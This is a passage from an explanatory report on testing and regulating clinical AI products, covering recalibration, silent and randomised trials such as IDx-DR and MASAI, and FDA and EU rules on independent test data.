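The evidence about Hospital 5 is also thin. Its mortality was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the others, and matching raised it only to 2.8%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the same inputs may carry a different risk there. But 2.7% of 1,672 patients is about 45 deaths, so chance alone could produce the difference. Matching on inputs removes one explanation for a drop, but the company still has to distinguish between the others.

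### What to do after a failure

The right repair depends on the cause. At the hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis and the alert has a net benefit of −11 per 1,000, the alert ranks patients as well as before, so it needs recalibration rather than new weights. Multiplying everyone's odds by (2/98)/(8/92), or 0.23, corrects for the lower prevalence and turns a predicted risk of 43% into 15%, the alert threshold. The alert then fires only for patients whose predicted risk was previously 43% or more. Keeping the old predictions and raising the threshold to 43% would produce the same alerts. The first hospital's results don't include a 43% threshold, but at 50% the alert would find between seven and eight cases per 1,000 and raise 21 false alarms, for a net benefit of about +4.

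If the predictions are also too extreme, the company can shrink them by adjusting the slope. If the inputs relate differently to sepsis at the second hospital, Debray and colleagues say the company may have to re-estimate individual weights or add new inputs. A model trained on the wrong definition of sepsis probably needs retraining on the right one.

A company sometimes can't tell whether to rebuild its model or test it on more patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate the uncertainty from limited development data from the uncertainty due to limited test data. In their case study, the development data accounted for 78% of the uncertainty in the calibration slope but only 12% for the Brier score. In a case like this, if the company is concerned about calibration, more test patients would help little, and it should develop the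 model on more data. A hospital deciding whether to buy a locked product can ignore the uncertainty from limited development data, because it will get only that version.

Any of these repairs uses the second hospital's outcomes to change the product, so its dataset becomes development data. As with a threshold chosen on the test data, an average prediction adjusted to match the number of cases will match it in those patients however badly the alert performs elsewhere. The damage depends on the repair, however:

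| Repair | What the same dataset can still test |
|---|---|
| New threshold | AUC and calibration, which don't depend on the threshold |
| Shift in all predictions | AUC, because the ranking stays the same |
| Shift and new slope | AUC, as long as the slope is positive |
| New weights or retraining | Nothing directly, because every measure may be too high |

Bootstrapping can estimate the optimism after retraining, as it did for the original model, but only for patients like those in the second hospital's records. To test the updated product properly, the company needs patients whose data influenced none of the changes. These could be later admissions to the hospital, or patients whose records the company set aside before it looked at any results. Estimating sensitivity to within five points would take about another 3,600 patients if 8% develop sepsis, and about 14,400 if 2% do.

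*Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, a review of AI for a blood-protein test, recommends reporting the original model's performance separately from its performance after local updating. Otherwise, readers may credit the original model with results that only the updated one achieved. If the company adjusts the alert at ten hospitals, it has ten versions to test, and a good result for one doesn't validate the others.

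## Testing the product prospectively

The company could run every test described so far on stored records. But some facts about the alert aren't in any hospital's stored records, and the company can learn them only by running the alert on patients as they arrive.

### What stored records leave out

Stored records often don't show which inputs were available when the alert had to make its prediction. Suppose the alert makes its prediction six hours after a patient reaches the ward. A nurse draws blood for a lactate test at hour five, and the laboratory reports the result at hour seven. If the archive files the result under the time of the blood draw, a test on the stored records would give the alert a lactate value that it would not have had on the ward.

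Image archives have a similar gap, because staff often retake or delete bad pictures. A product that reads retinal photographs in a clinic will also receive dark and blurred ones, and it needs a way to handle those patients.

Records made before the alert existed can't show how staff will respond to it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns of alarm fatigue, which leads staff to ignore alerts, and of automation bias, in which they defer to the software even when their own judgment would have been correct. Even if a nurse responds well, the patient may not benefit, because the doctor may have been about to start treatment anyway.

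Three prospective designs fill different gaps:

| Design | Who sees the output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody involved in care | Does the product work on this hospital's live data? |
| Prospective accuracy study | Often nobody, though ordinary staff may operate the product | How often is the locked product right when its intended users run it? |
| Randomised trial | Staff caring for one of two groups | Does using the product change care or outcomes? |

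### When an alert prevents the outcome it predicts

Once staff act on an alert, its accuracy becomes hard to measure. At the first hospital, the sepsis alert fired for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 200 developed sepsis. Suppose the hospital switches the alert on, doctors treat all 200 patients early, and the treatment prevents half of the 60 cases. The alert fires for the same patients as before, but the records now look worse:

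| | Nobody sees the alert | Doctors act on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 50 |
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Alerts not followed by sepsis | 140 | 170 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Thirty correct predictions now count as false alarms. If the treatment had prevented all 60 cases, the measured sensitivity would be zero, and the alert would look useless when it was helping most. If a company retrained its model on these records, the model would also underestimate the risk such patients face when doctors don't respond to the alerts.

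An alert can also seem more accurate than it is if it prompts staff to look for the condition. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built a model that predicts delirium, a sudden state of confusion that staff often overlook. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes*, the model alerts a specially trained team, which assesses the patient. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports that when the researchers ran the model live at a second hospital in the same system, without retraining, its AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 at the first hospital. The monthly share of patients found to have delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%.

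Delirium itself probably did not double, so the team must have found many cases that staff would otherwise have missed. Finding them is useful, but it makes the model's accuracy harder to measure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have delirium, and ward staff working alone recognise half the cases. A model flags 300 patients, 140 of whom have delirium, so its true sensitivity is 70%. If a team assesses everyone the model flags, it finds all 140, while ward staff find 30 of the other 60. The sensitivity calculated from the records is then 140/170, or 82%.

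Hiding the output removes both effects, because doctors treat and examine patients as they would without the product. But it doesn't correct labels that were already incomplete. In a silent run of the delirium model, ward staff would recognise 70 of the delirium cases the model flagged and 30 of those it missed. The measured sensitivity would be correct, at 70%, but the measured positive predictive value would be 23% instead of the true 47%. A silent trial of such a model therefore needs someone to assess a sample of patients independently, including patients the model did not flag.

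Randomisation is another way to deal with the feedback. If half the patients have a live alert and half have a silent one, the company can compare how many in each group develop sepsis, which in the example would be 50 per 1,000 with the live alert and 80 per 1,000 with the silent one. The silent group also gives an undistorted measure of accuracy. This works only if what nurses learn from the live alerts doesn't change how they treat patients in the silent group, so a trial may need to randomise whole wards or hospitals instead of individual patients.

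### Silent trials

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. The hospital connects the product to its live systems and stores each output with a timestamp, but nobody treating the patients sees the outputs. Researchers later compare them with what happened to the patients.

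*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and the hospital hid the predictions from clinicians. If clinicians had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned a discharge for day five and made the prediction come true. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which is set in the English health service, gives safety as another reason for hiding the output, because an untested product could delay care or mislead radiologists.

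*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a silent run can reveal. Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that release the immune system to attack tumours, but in up to 40% of patients it also attacks healthy organs. Doctors often record these side effects only in written notes, so drug trial staff have to read the notes to find them. The researchers built a system on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that extracts six types of these side effects from each note, along with their severity and whether the doctor blamed the drug.

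The team first tested the system on 263 stored notes that experts had labelled, after using 26 others to refine the instructions. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for detecting a current side effect. The team then ran the system silently for three months in 2025, on 884 new notes in near-real time. F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones, and the system's severity grades matched a human reviewer's in 62% of notes.

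The 0.72 pools severity, blame and certainty, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.92. But the F1 for blame alone was 0.92 to 0.94 on the stored notes and 0.77 in the silent run, so a real drop seems likely. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients. The drop harmed no one because nobody had relied on the system yet.

The silent run couldn't show whether the system would help its intended users, so the researchers asked 17 trial staff to review 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without, in a random order. With the system's help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff were somewhat more likely to get every label right (odds ratio 1.45, 95% interval 1.01 to 2.08).

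Agreement between staff rose much more, from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because reviewers who all accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong, and accuracy on severity grades alone did not clearly improve.

Silent trials vary in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the scoping review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure, and a lack of clear guidelines. A hospital told that a product has passed a silent trial should ask who established the outcomes and whether the product ran on live data throughout.

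### IDx-DR and the prospective accuracy study

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR is software that analyzes retinal photographs in a primary care office to detect more than mild retinopathy, without a doctor looking at them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017.

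The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and several of the researchers had ties to the company. To protect the result, a separate company locked the software before the trial and held the images and results where IDx couldn't access them. The sites' own staff took the photographs. None had photographed an eye before, and each had four hours of training.

The reference standard was based on much better evidence than the software received. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's answers. The team also scanned the retina's layers to look for swelling.

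Of the 819 patients with usable results from both the software and the reference standard, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. In the planned analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The specificity figure includes a correction because, partway through the trial, the team began recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

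The paper describes these results as exceeding targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the trial formally tested only whether they were above 75% and 77.5%. The sensitivity estimate is above 85%, but part of its interval is below, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity of, say, 83%. That would still compare well with eye specialists examining the retina directly, who detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies that used the same grading scale.

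A stored dataset could not have shown how often the software would reject a patient's photographs as unusable. It rejected those of 33 of the 852 patients whom the expert readers had graded, or about 4%. The rate was this low partly because the software checked quality on the spot, so staff could try again. They could make three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more. Almost a quarter of patients needed the drops, and a clinic without time for them would have more failures.

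Ten of the 33 patients rejected for unusable photographs had more than mild retinopathy. Counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity from 87% to 83%, but referring everyone with unusable photographs would raise it to 88%. The product's accuracy therefore depends partly on the clinic's rule for handling unusable photographs, which isn't part of the model. In the worst case, where the software was wrong about all 40 patients without a complete expert grading, sensitivity would be 80.7%.

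An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to be lower in the trial and suggest three causes. The trial's reference standard covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, novices took the photographs, and the patients were less selected. The first cause is a change in how sensitivity was measured. The laboratory experts had graded the same limited images that the software used and could not have noticed disease outside the frame, so the 97% was partly due to a weak reference standard.

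The FDA authorised IDx-DR based on this trial. It was the first diagnostic AI the FDA had allowed to work without a clinician's interpretation. The trial did not follow patients to find out whether those with a positive result saw an eye doctor or kept more of their sight.

### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Google's retinopathy software had matched specialists on stored photographs before clinics in Thailand began using it. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed patients.

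The study's rules required patients to be referred to a specialist, who could be far away, if the model rejected their photograph. Some nurses thought this was an unnecessary burden and discouraged patients from taking part. The clinics would have had a serious problem even if the model were as accurate as before on the photographs it accepted.

Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a prospective test of the software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the photographs. However, the programme referred 31.5% of patients, some for retinopathy and others for unusable images or poor eyesight,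 so specialists still had a heavy workload. The early difficulties were a reason to change the rooms and the referral rules, and retraining the model would not have fixed them.

### MASAI and the randomised trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested an arrangement in which software scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist reads mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A silent run could have measured how well the scores predict cancer, but not how many cancers a single radiologist would miss after the software gave a low score, because two radiologists would still have read every mammogram.

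Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in an interim safety check of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The main outcome took longer. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results:

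| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, is within that limit. The result doesn't show that AI lowered the rate, because the difference of about 82 cancers against 93 could easily be due to chance. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That reduction is valuable even if interval cancers did not fall, since the results were at least about as good.

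The rise in sensitivity needs more careful interpretation. According to the position paper, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or about 340 cancers compared with 260. When interval cancers are included, the AI group had roughly 65 more cancers in total, although randomisation should have made the two groups nearly equal. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The AI group must therefore include cancers that would otherwise have been found in a later round, or that would never have caused harm.

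Finding harmless cancers raises the measured sensitivity but doesn't help anyone. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been between 78% and 79%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The position paper argues that these were mostly small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. But slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm are often small and confined to the breast too. Results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on deaths, would show more clearly whether finding the extra cancers helps patients.

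The delirium model lacks this kind of evidence. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* compared patients at the model's first hospital before and after the hospital switched it on. Detection rose fourfold, and patients received lower daily doses of three sedating drugs or drug classes. Patients in the later group also stayed in hospital longer, which the researchers attribute to that group being sicker and having more delirium. That may be right, but without a control group from the same months, nobody can separate the model's effect from the change in patients.

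Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 published randomised trials of medical AI reported positive results on their primary endpoints. A buyer can't conclude from this that four in five products help patients, because companies rarely run a trial on a product they expect to fail, and failed trials are less likely to be published.

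### Trials that outlast the model

Developers object that prospective tests take too long. The first woman joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, but version 2.1 was available by then. The silent run of the system for reading cancer notes ended in July 2025, and its paper came out 15 months later. A hospital that waits for such results may find that the tested product is no longer sold.

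This objection is strong against randomised trials, which *AI as an intervention* also describes as expensive, but much weaker against silent trials. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the product predicts. MASAI needed up to two years of follow-up after each woman's screening to count interval cancers, whereas the sepsis alert predicts only two days ahead. If three hospitals together admitted 60 eligible patients a day, they would take two months to reach the 3,600 patients needed to estimate sensitivity to within five points. If only 2% of patients had sepsis, reaching that precision would take eight months.

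Prospective accuracy studies can also be quick. IDx-DR's trial enrolled its patients in about half a year. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective accuracy studies of a later product, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

A trial of an old version can still be informative about a new one, because it tests a way of working as well as a model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions of the mammography software on stored Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. So the update probably wouldn't make MASAI's arrangement less safe, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent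 more interval cancers. This assumes that radiologists respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones, and that the new version doesn't give many more healthy women a 10, which would increase the workload.

A hospital can run a new version silently beside the old one and compare them on the same patients. But the feedback problem returns if staff are acting on the old version's alerts. Suppose both versions of the sepsis alert identify the same patient, the old one fires, and treatment prevents the sepsis. The new version's correct prediction will count as a false alarm. The comparison will tend to favour a new version that flags different patients, because nobody has treated those patients early. Withholding the live alert from a randomly chosen group would solve this, but may be unethical once a trial has shown that the alert helps.

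It seems reasonable to ask for one randomised trial of any way of using the product that could harm patients if it failed, and a silent run of each later version before staff see its output. If different staff read the output, or staff respond to it differently, the product would need a new trial even if the model is unchanged. A company that updates its model too often for even a two-month silent run can release fewer updates. Otherwise, each hospital will be using a version whose accuracy nobody has measured on live patients.

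## What regulators ask for and what manufacturers report

Testing at other hospitals costs money, and a company with a good internal score has little commercial reason to run a test that may produce a lower one. Regulators can make such tests a condition of selling the product. In the US, most of what the FDA has written about test data for AI is advice, and its binding rules vary by device type.

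### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance covers what a manufacturer submits before selling an AI-enabled device. The manufacturer should describe how it kept the test data away from the developers and explain why its validation data provide "a robust external validation". The explanation can describe the test sites, because the FDA thinks test data should generally come from sites the developer did not use.

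The FDA considers a single site useful for early checks but generally not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients. It gives at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems as an example of what may be appropriate. If hospitals were drawn at random, there would still be a one in four chance that a product performs worse at the next hospital than at all three test sites. With eight test sites, the chance would be one in nine.

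Under this guidance, the sepsis company's 1,000 test patients would be a weak basis for a submission because they all came from the development hospital, even though the company could show that it had sequestered them. The FDA wants data from other sites for essentially the reason given in Premise 3, and one of its examples of a shortcut is a ruler in photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer.

Several other recommendations limit what a company can do with its test data:

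- The company should process test data only as the finished product would process data in use. It can delete incomplete records from the training data, but not from the test data unless the product would reject such patients as well.
- It should justify any repeated test and any departure from the analysis plan.
- It should report results by clinical site and by equipment, as well as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. These subgroups need enough patients for the results to mean something, but the study needs full statistical power for a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about it.
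- If it uses foreign data, it should explain how the patients and their medical care compare with those in the US. The FDA adds that AI-enabled devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices do.

None of this is binding. The document is a draft, and even the final version would only describe the FDA's current thinking. The FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean recommended but not required, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But the FDA decides whether the product can be sold, so a company that tests at one site would be wise to have a good explanation ready.

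The draft is addressed to manufacturers. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

### What binding device rules require

In the US, the FDA sets binding requirements for test data one device type at a time. When a company brings the first device of a new, moderate-risk type to market, the FDA can put that type in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and attach legal requirements called "special controls". Every later device of that type must also meet them, and its maker must show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

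On 30 November 2026 the FDA issued final orders for two types of software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One type predicts how tissue will look after a doctor destroys a tumour with heat. The other analyses video from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. The FDA had classified both types in December 2023, when it authorised the first product of each, and the orders added those classifications to the Code of Federal Regulations.

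The two sets of controls treat test data very differently. The rule for capsule-endoscopy software, as set out in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, states that the test dataset "must be from sites that are different" from those used in training or development. The rule for tissue software, reproduced in Innolitics' *BioTraceIO Lite*, requires clinical testing under the expected conditions of use but doesn't mention development data or sites. A rule in the eCFR for another device that works with medical images falls between the two:

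| Device type | What the binding rule demands of the test data |
|---|---|
| Tissue response after heat treatment | Clinical testing under the expected conditions of use |
| Another image-based device | Independence from the training and development data, with enough cases from important groups of patients |
| Capsule-endoscopy analysis | Representative patients, from sites not used in training or development |

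A random split of one hospital's patients could meet the independence requirement in the middle row if "independent" means only that no patient or image appears in both parts of the split. It could not meet the requirement in the last row. So the middle rule addresses Premise 2, and only the capsule rule clearly addresses Premise 3.

The difference may reflect the products that came first. BioTraceIO Lite, the first tissue product, uses ultrasound to detect the gas bubbles that form in heated liver tissue, and estimates from them the area of destroyed tissue that a CT scan will show 24 hours later. This task is narrower than recognising any lesion in the bowel, and it relies on a known physical process. But the rule covers the whole device type. A later company could build a neural network for the same task, and the special controls alone would not require it to test at new sites, though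 an FDA reviewer could still ask for that.

BioTraceIO Lite's maker ran a better study than the text of the rule requires. It tested the software prospectively at six US sites and compared the software's maps with the 24-hour scans using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two shapes share divided by the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match. The software's maps averaged 85.5%, while CT scans taken immediately after treatment, which doctors normally rely on, averaged 76.8%. The study was small. Of the 64 patients who enrolled, 50 were in the main analysis, and 44 of those 50 were white.

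### How the first capsule product met its rule

NaviCam ProScan, the first capsule-endoscopy product, shows how a manufacturer can satisfy a separate-site rule and still leave a gap in validation. Its maker, Ankon, collected videos from 2,642 patients at eight Chinese institutions. Ankon trained the part that finds lesions on videos from 1,476 of these patients and tested it on videos from 218 others. No patient was in both groups, but both groups came from the same dataset, so this was internal validation.

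The results differ greatly depending on whether one counts images or patients. The software correctly passed 97.5% of 15,115 normal images but only 37% of 89 patients without a lesion, because one false alarm anywhere in a video counts against the whole patient. If errors were independent, a 2.5% error rate per image would reduce the patient-level figure to about 37% with just 40 normal images per patient. A brochure that gave only the image-level result would be accurate, but a doctor reading it would not expect the software to flag something in most healthy patients.

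The separate sites were seven European centres in a prospective trial. Doctors there read videos from 133 patients without the software, and doctors at another centre then read the same videos with it. An expert board judged that 105 patients had a lesion likely to explain their bleeding. Doctors without the software identified 83 of these patients, and doctors with it identified 98. The average reading time fell from about 34 minutes to about four.

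This is useful evidence that the software helps experienced doctors, but the study measured the doctors and the software together. Nobody recorded how often the software alone was wrong on the European videos. The only figures for the software alone therefore come from the same source as its training data, a weakness the separate-site rule is meant to prevent.

The reference standard also had a flaw. The board consisted of five of the 22 doctors whose reading the trial was testing, and it re-examined cases where its reading differed from theirs. That may help explain why neither way of reading produced any false positives.

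The FDA acknowledged most of the gap, noting that the internal data were entirely Asian and the trial entirely European, and that it couldn't rule out differences between populations that neither study had addressed. It authorised the product anyway, because doctors still review the findings and the software saves a lot of time. It requires Ankon to run a study after launch that measures the software's output before a doctor sees it, on data independent of the training data, and then update the label. None of the studies in the FDA's summary took place in the US. The decision came more than a year before the draft guidance, but it shows that the FDA can accept foreign data and leave some of the validation until after a product is on sale.

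Competing products must meet the same requirement. The FDA cleared a second product of this type, Deep Capsule from the Portuguese company Digestaid, in March 2026, a year after receiving the application. Digestaid could cite a product already on the market, but the special controls still required test data from sites it had not used in development.

### International principles and European law

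*Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles agreed by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Regulators and standards bodies can build on these principles, which aren't law themselves. The fourth is that training datasets should be independent of test sets, and that developers should consider every potential source of dependence, including patients, sites and data acquisition.

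The sepsis company's split by patient removes only the dependence between training and test data that comes from shared patients. Testing on data from a second hospital would also remove the dependence that comes from a shared site. But if that hospital uses the same brand of monitor and the same record system, some dependence will remain because both hospitals collect data in similar ways.

Under the same principle, the extent of external validation should be proportionate to risk. This is more flexible than the FDA's draft, which generally calls for different sites. Dividing effort by risk seems sensible, since a mistake by software that diagnoses patients without a doctor does more harm than a mistake by software that sorts a reading list. But the company usually makes the first risk assessment, and it has an interest in rating the risk as low.

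The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to support a device with sufficient clinical evidence, keep collecting evidence after launch, and verify and validate software in line with the state of the art. It doesn't prescribe a separate test dataset for AI, so it is largely up to the notified body, the private organisation that certifies the device, to judge whether one hospital's data are enough.

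Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's approval, as most diagnostic software does. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for such devices to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical and functional setting where the device will be used. A manufacturer selling a clinical alert across Europe would find it hard to meet that standard with records from one hospital, although the Act doesn't explicitly require test data from a different site.

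The Act also uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense. It defines validation data as data for evaluating and tuning a trained system, and allows them to be part of the training dataset. Testing data are for an independent evaluation before the product goes on sale. A company that sells in both markets therefore has to use the word differently in its EU documentation and its FDA submission.

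As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so for now most of the requirements for these devices come from the Medical Device Regulation.

### What the public summaries disclose

When the FDA authorises a device, it normally publishes a summary of the evidence. Researchers have used these summaries to study how manufacturers test their products, and the testing looks poor. But a summary can omit a test that the company ran, so missing information doesn't show that the test wasn't done.

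Readers can easily mistake a missing report of multi-site testing for evidence that a device was tested at only one site. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an early survey, examined 130 devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020 and found no public report of multi-site testing for 93 of them. Summaries for only four of the 93 said they had been tested at a single site. The summaries for the other 89 did not give the number of sites. Of the 41 summaries that did, 12 reported one or two.

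The same survey found no test-set size for 59 of the 130 devices, and the median for the rest was about 300 patients or images. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. The evidence for 126 devices was entirely retrospective.

The survey also examined how evaluating a model at only a few sites can hide poor performance elsewhere. PharmaNewsIntel's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* reports that models for detecting collapsed lung on X-rays did well on patients from the NIH but much worse on patients from Stanford and a Boston hospital.

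A larger and more recent survey separates silence from an admission. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices:

| What the public documents report | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% of 903 |
| That no such study took place | 218 | 24% of 903 |
| Neither | 180 | 20% of 903 |
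| A prospective study | 41 | 8% of 505 |
| A randomised study | 12 | 2% of 505 |
| Results or data by sex | 145 | 29% of 505 |
| Results or data by age group | 117 | 23% of 505 |

So about a quarter of the devices had no clinical performance study by the manufacturer's own account, and for another fifth, readers can't tell.

Even the 218 devices are not necessarily untested. The FDA's summary for NaviCam ProScan lists a test on 218 Chinese patients under "nonclinical" studies because the company ran the software on stored videos. If Ankon had done no further study, a survey could have recorded the product as having no clinical study, even though the test reported sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals. Some devices, such as those that reduce noise in an image, also need little clinical evidence. The surveys show that a hospital often can't find out how a product performed on independent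 patients, but not how many companies never checked.

The FDA's reviewers see the full submission, but a hospital has only the public summary and whatever the seller chooses to share. If neither gives the number of test sites, the hospital has no more reason to trust the product at its own site than if the company had tested it at only one. The hospital can ask the seller for the number, and a company with good results from several sites has an incentive to answer.

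The ProScan summary shows that fuller disclosure is practical. It gives the number of patients and institutions, the patients' ages and sexes, the table of right and wrong answers, and the limits of the evidence. The special controls for that device type require the label to describe the testing and the patients, so later manufacturers can't leave these out. The FDA's draft guidance would encourage similar disclosure for other devices. It includes an example of a public summary with a "model card", a short standard description of a model and its evidence, but manufacturers would not have to use one.

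### Missing validation and recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, as one would expect if skipping validation let bad products through. Of the 950 authorised devices studied, 60 had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement.

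The link between recalls and missing validation is fairly weak support for the argument for separate data. A recall requires someone to notice a fault, which is more likely when a product is widely used. Large companies sell more widely, and they may also be more likely to release minor updates of older products without a new clinical study. These patterns could produce the link even if validation prevented no recalls. Some recalls also concern faults, such as software that freezes, that an accuracy test on a second hospital's records wouldn't catch.

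On the other hand, poor disclosure could make a real link look smaller than it is. If some companies tested their products well but didn't report it, their devices are counted in the "no reported validation" group, which makes the two groups look more alike. A better study would use the full submissions and compare devices of the same type, age and number of users.

### Generative AI devices

All these rules assume that a product's output can be scored against a reference standard. The sepsis alert gives one number, and two days later the record shows whether the patient developed sepsis. A generative model's free-text answers to a doctor's questions are harder to score. One answer can be right about the diagnosis, wrong about the dose and misleading in what it leaves out, and a small change in the question may change the answer.

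The IMDRF expects generative AI to make it harder to demonstrate a device's performance. It also points out that such products may be based on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and controls. The manufacturer then can't easily rule out that its test cases were in that model's training data.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA said these devices may pose risks that traditional software and other AI do not. A discussion paper creates no requirements and comes one stage before draft guidance. According to Taylor, drafting guidance on generative AI is one of the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

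Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties, and worry about confusion among regulators. In the US, state boards license doctors based on examinations and supervised practice rather than measured sensitivity and specificity.

Assessing a device as doctors are assessed, by examination and supervised practice, would not remove the need for separate data, because a general-purpose model may have trained on published examination questions. Supervised practice would be closer to a prospective validation, since the patients would be new to the model. But unlike a doctor, a foundation model can be replaced overnight by the company behind it, and the result would then apply only to the old version.

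## When one dataset can be enough, and when a second is not

Device regulation mostly concerns products that companies sell. Many hospitals also build models for their own patients, and there is much less reason to test those at another hospital.

### A model that stays at one hospital

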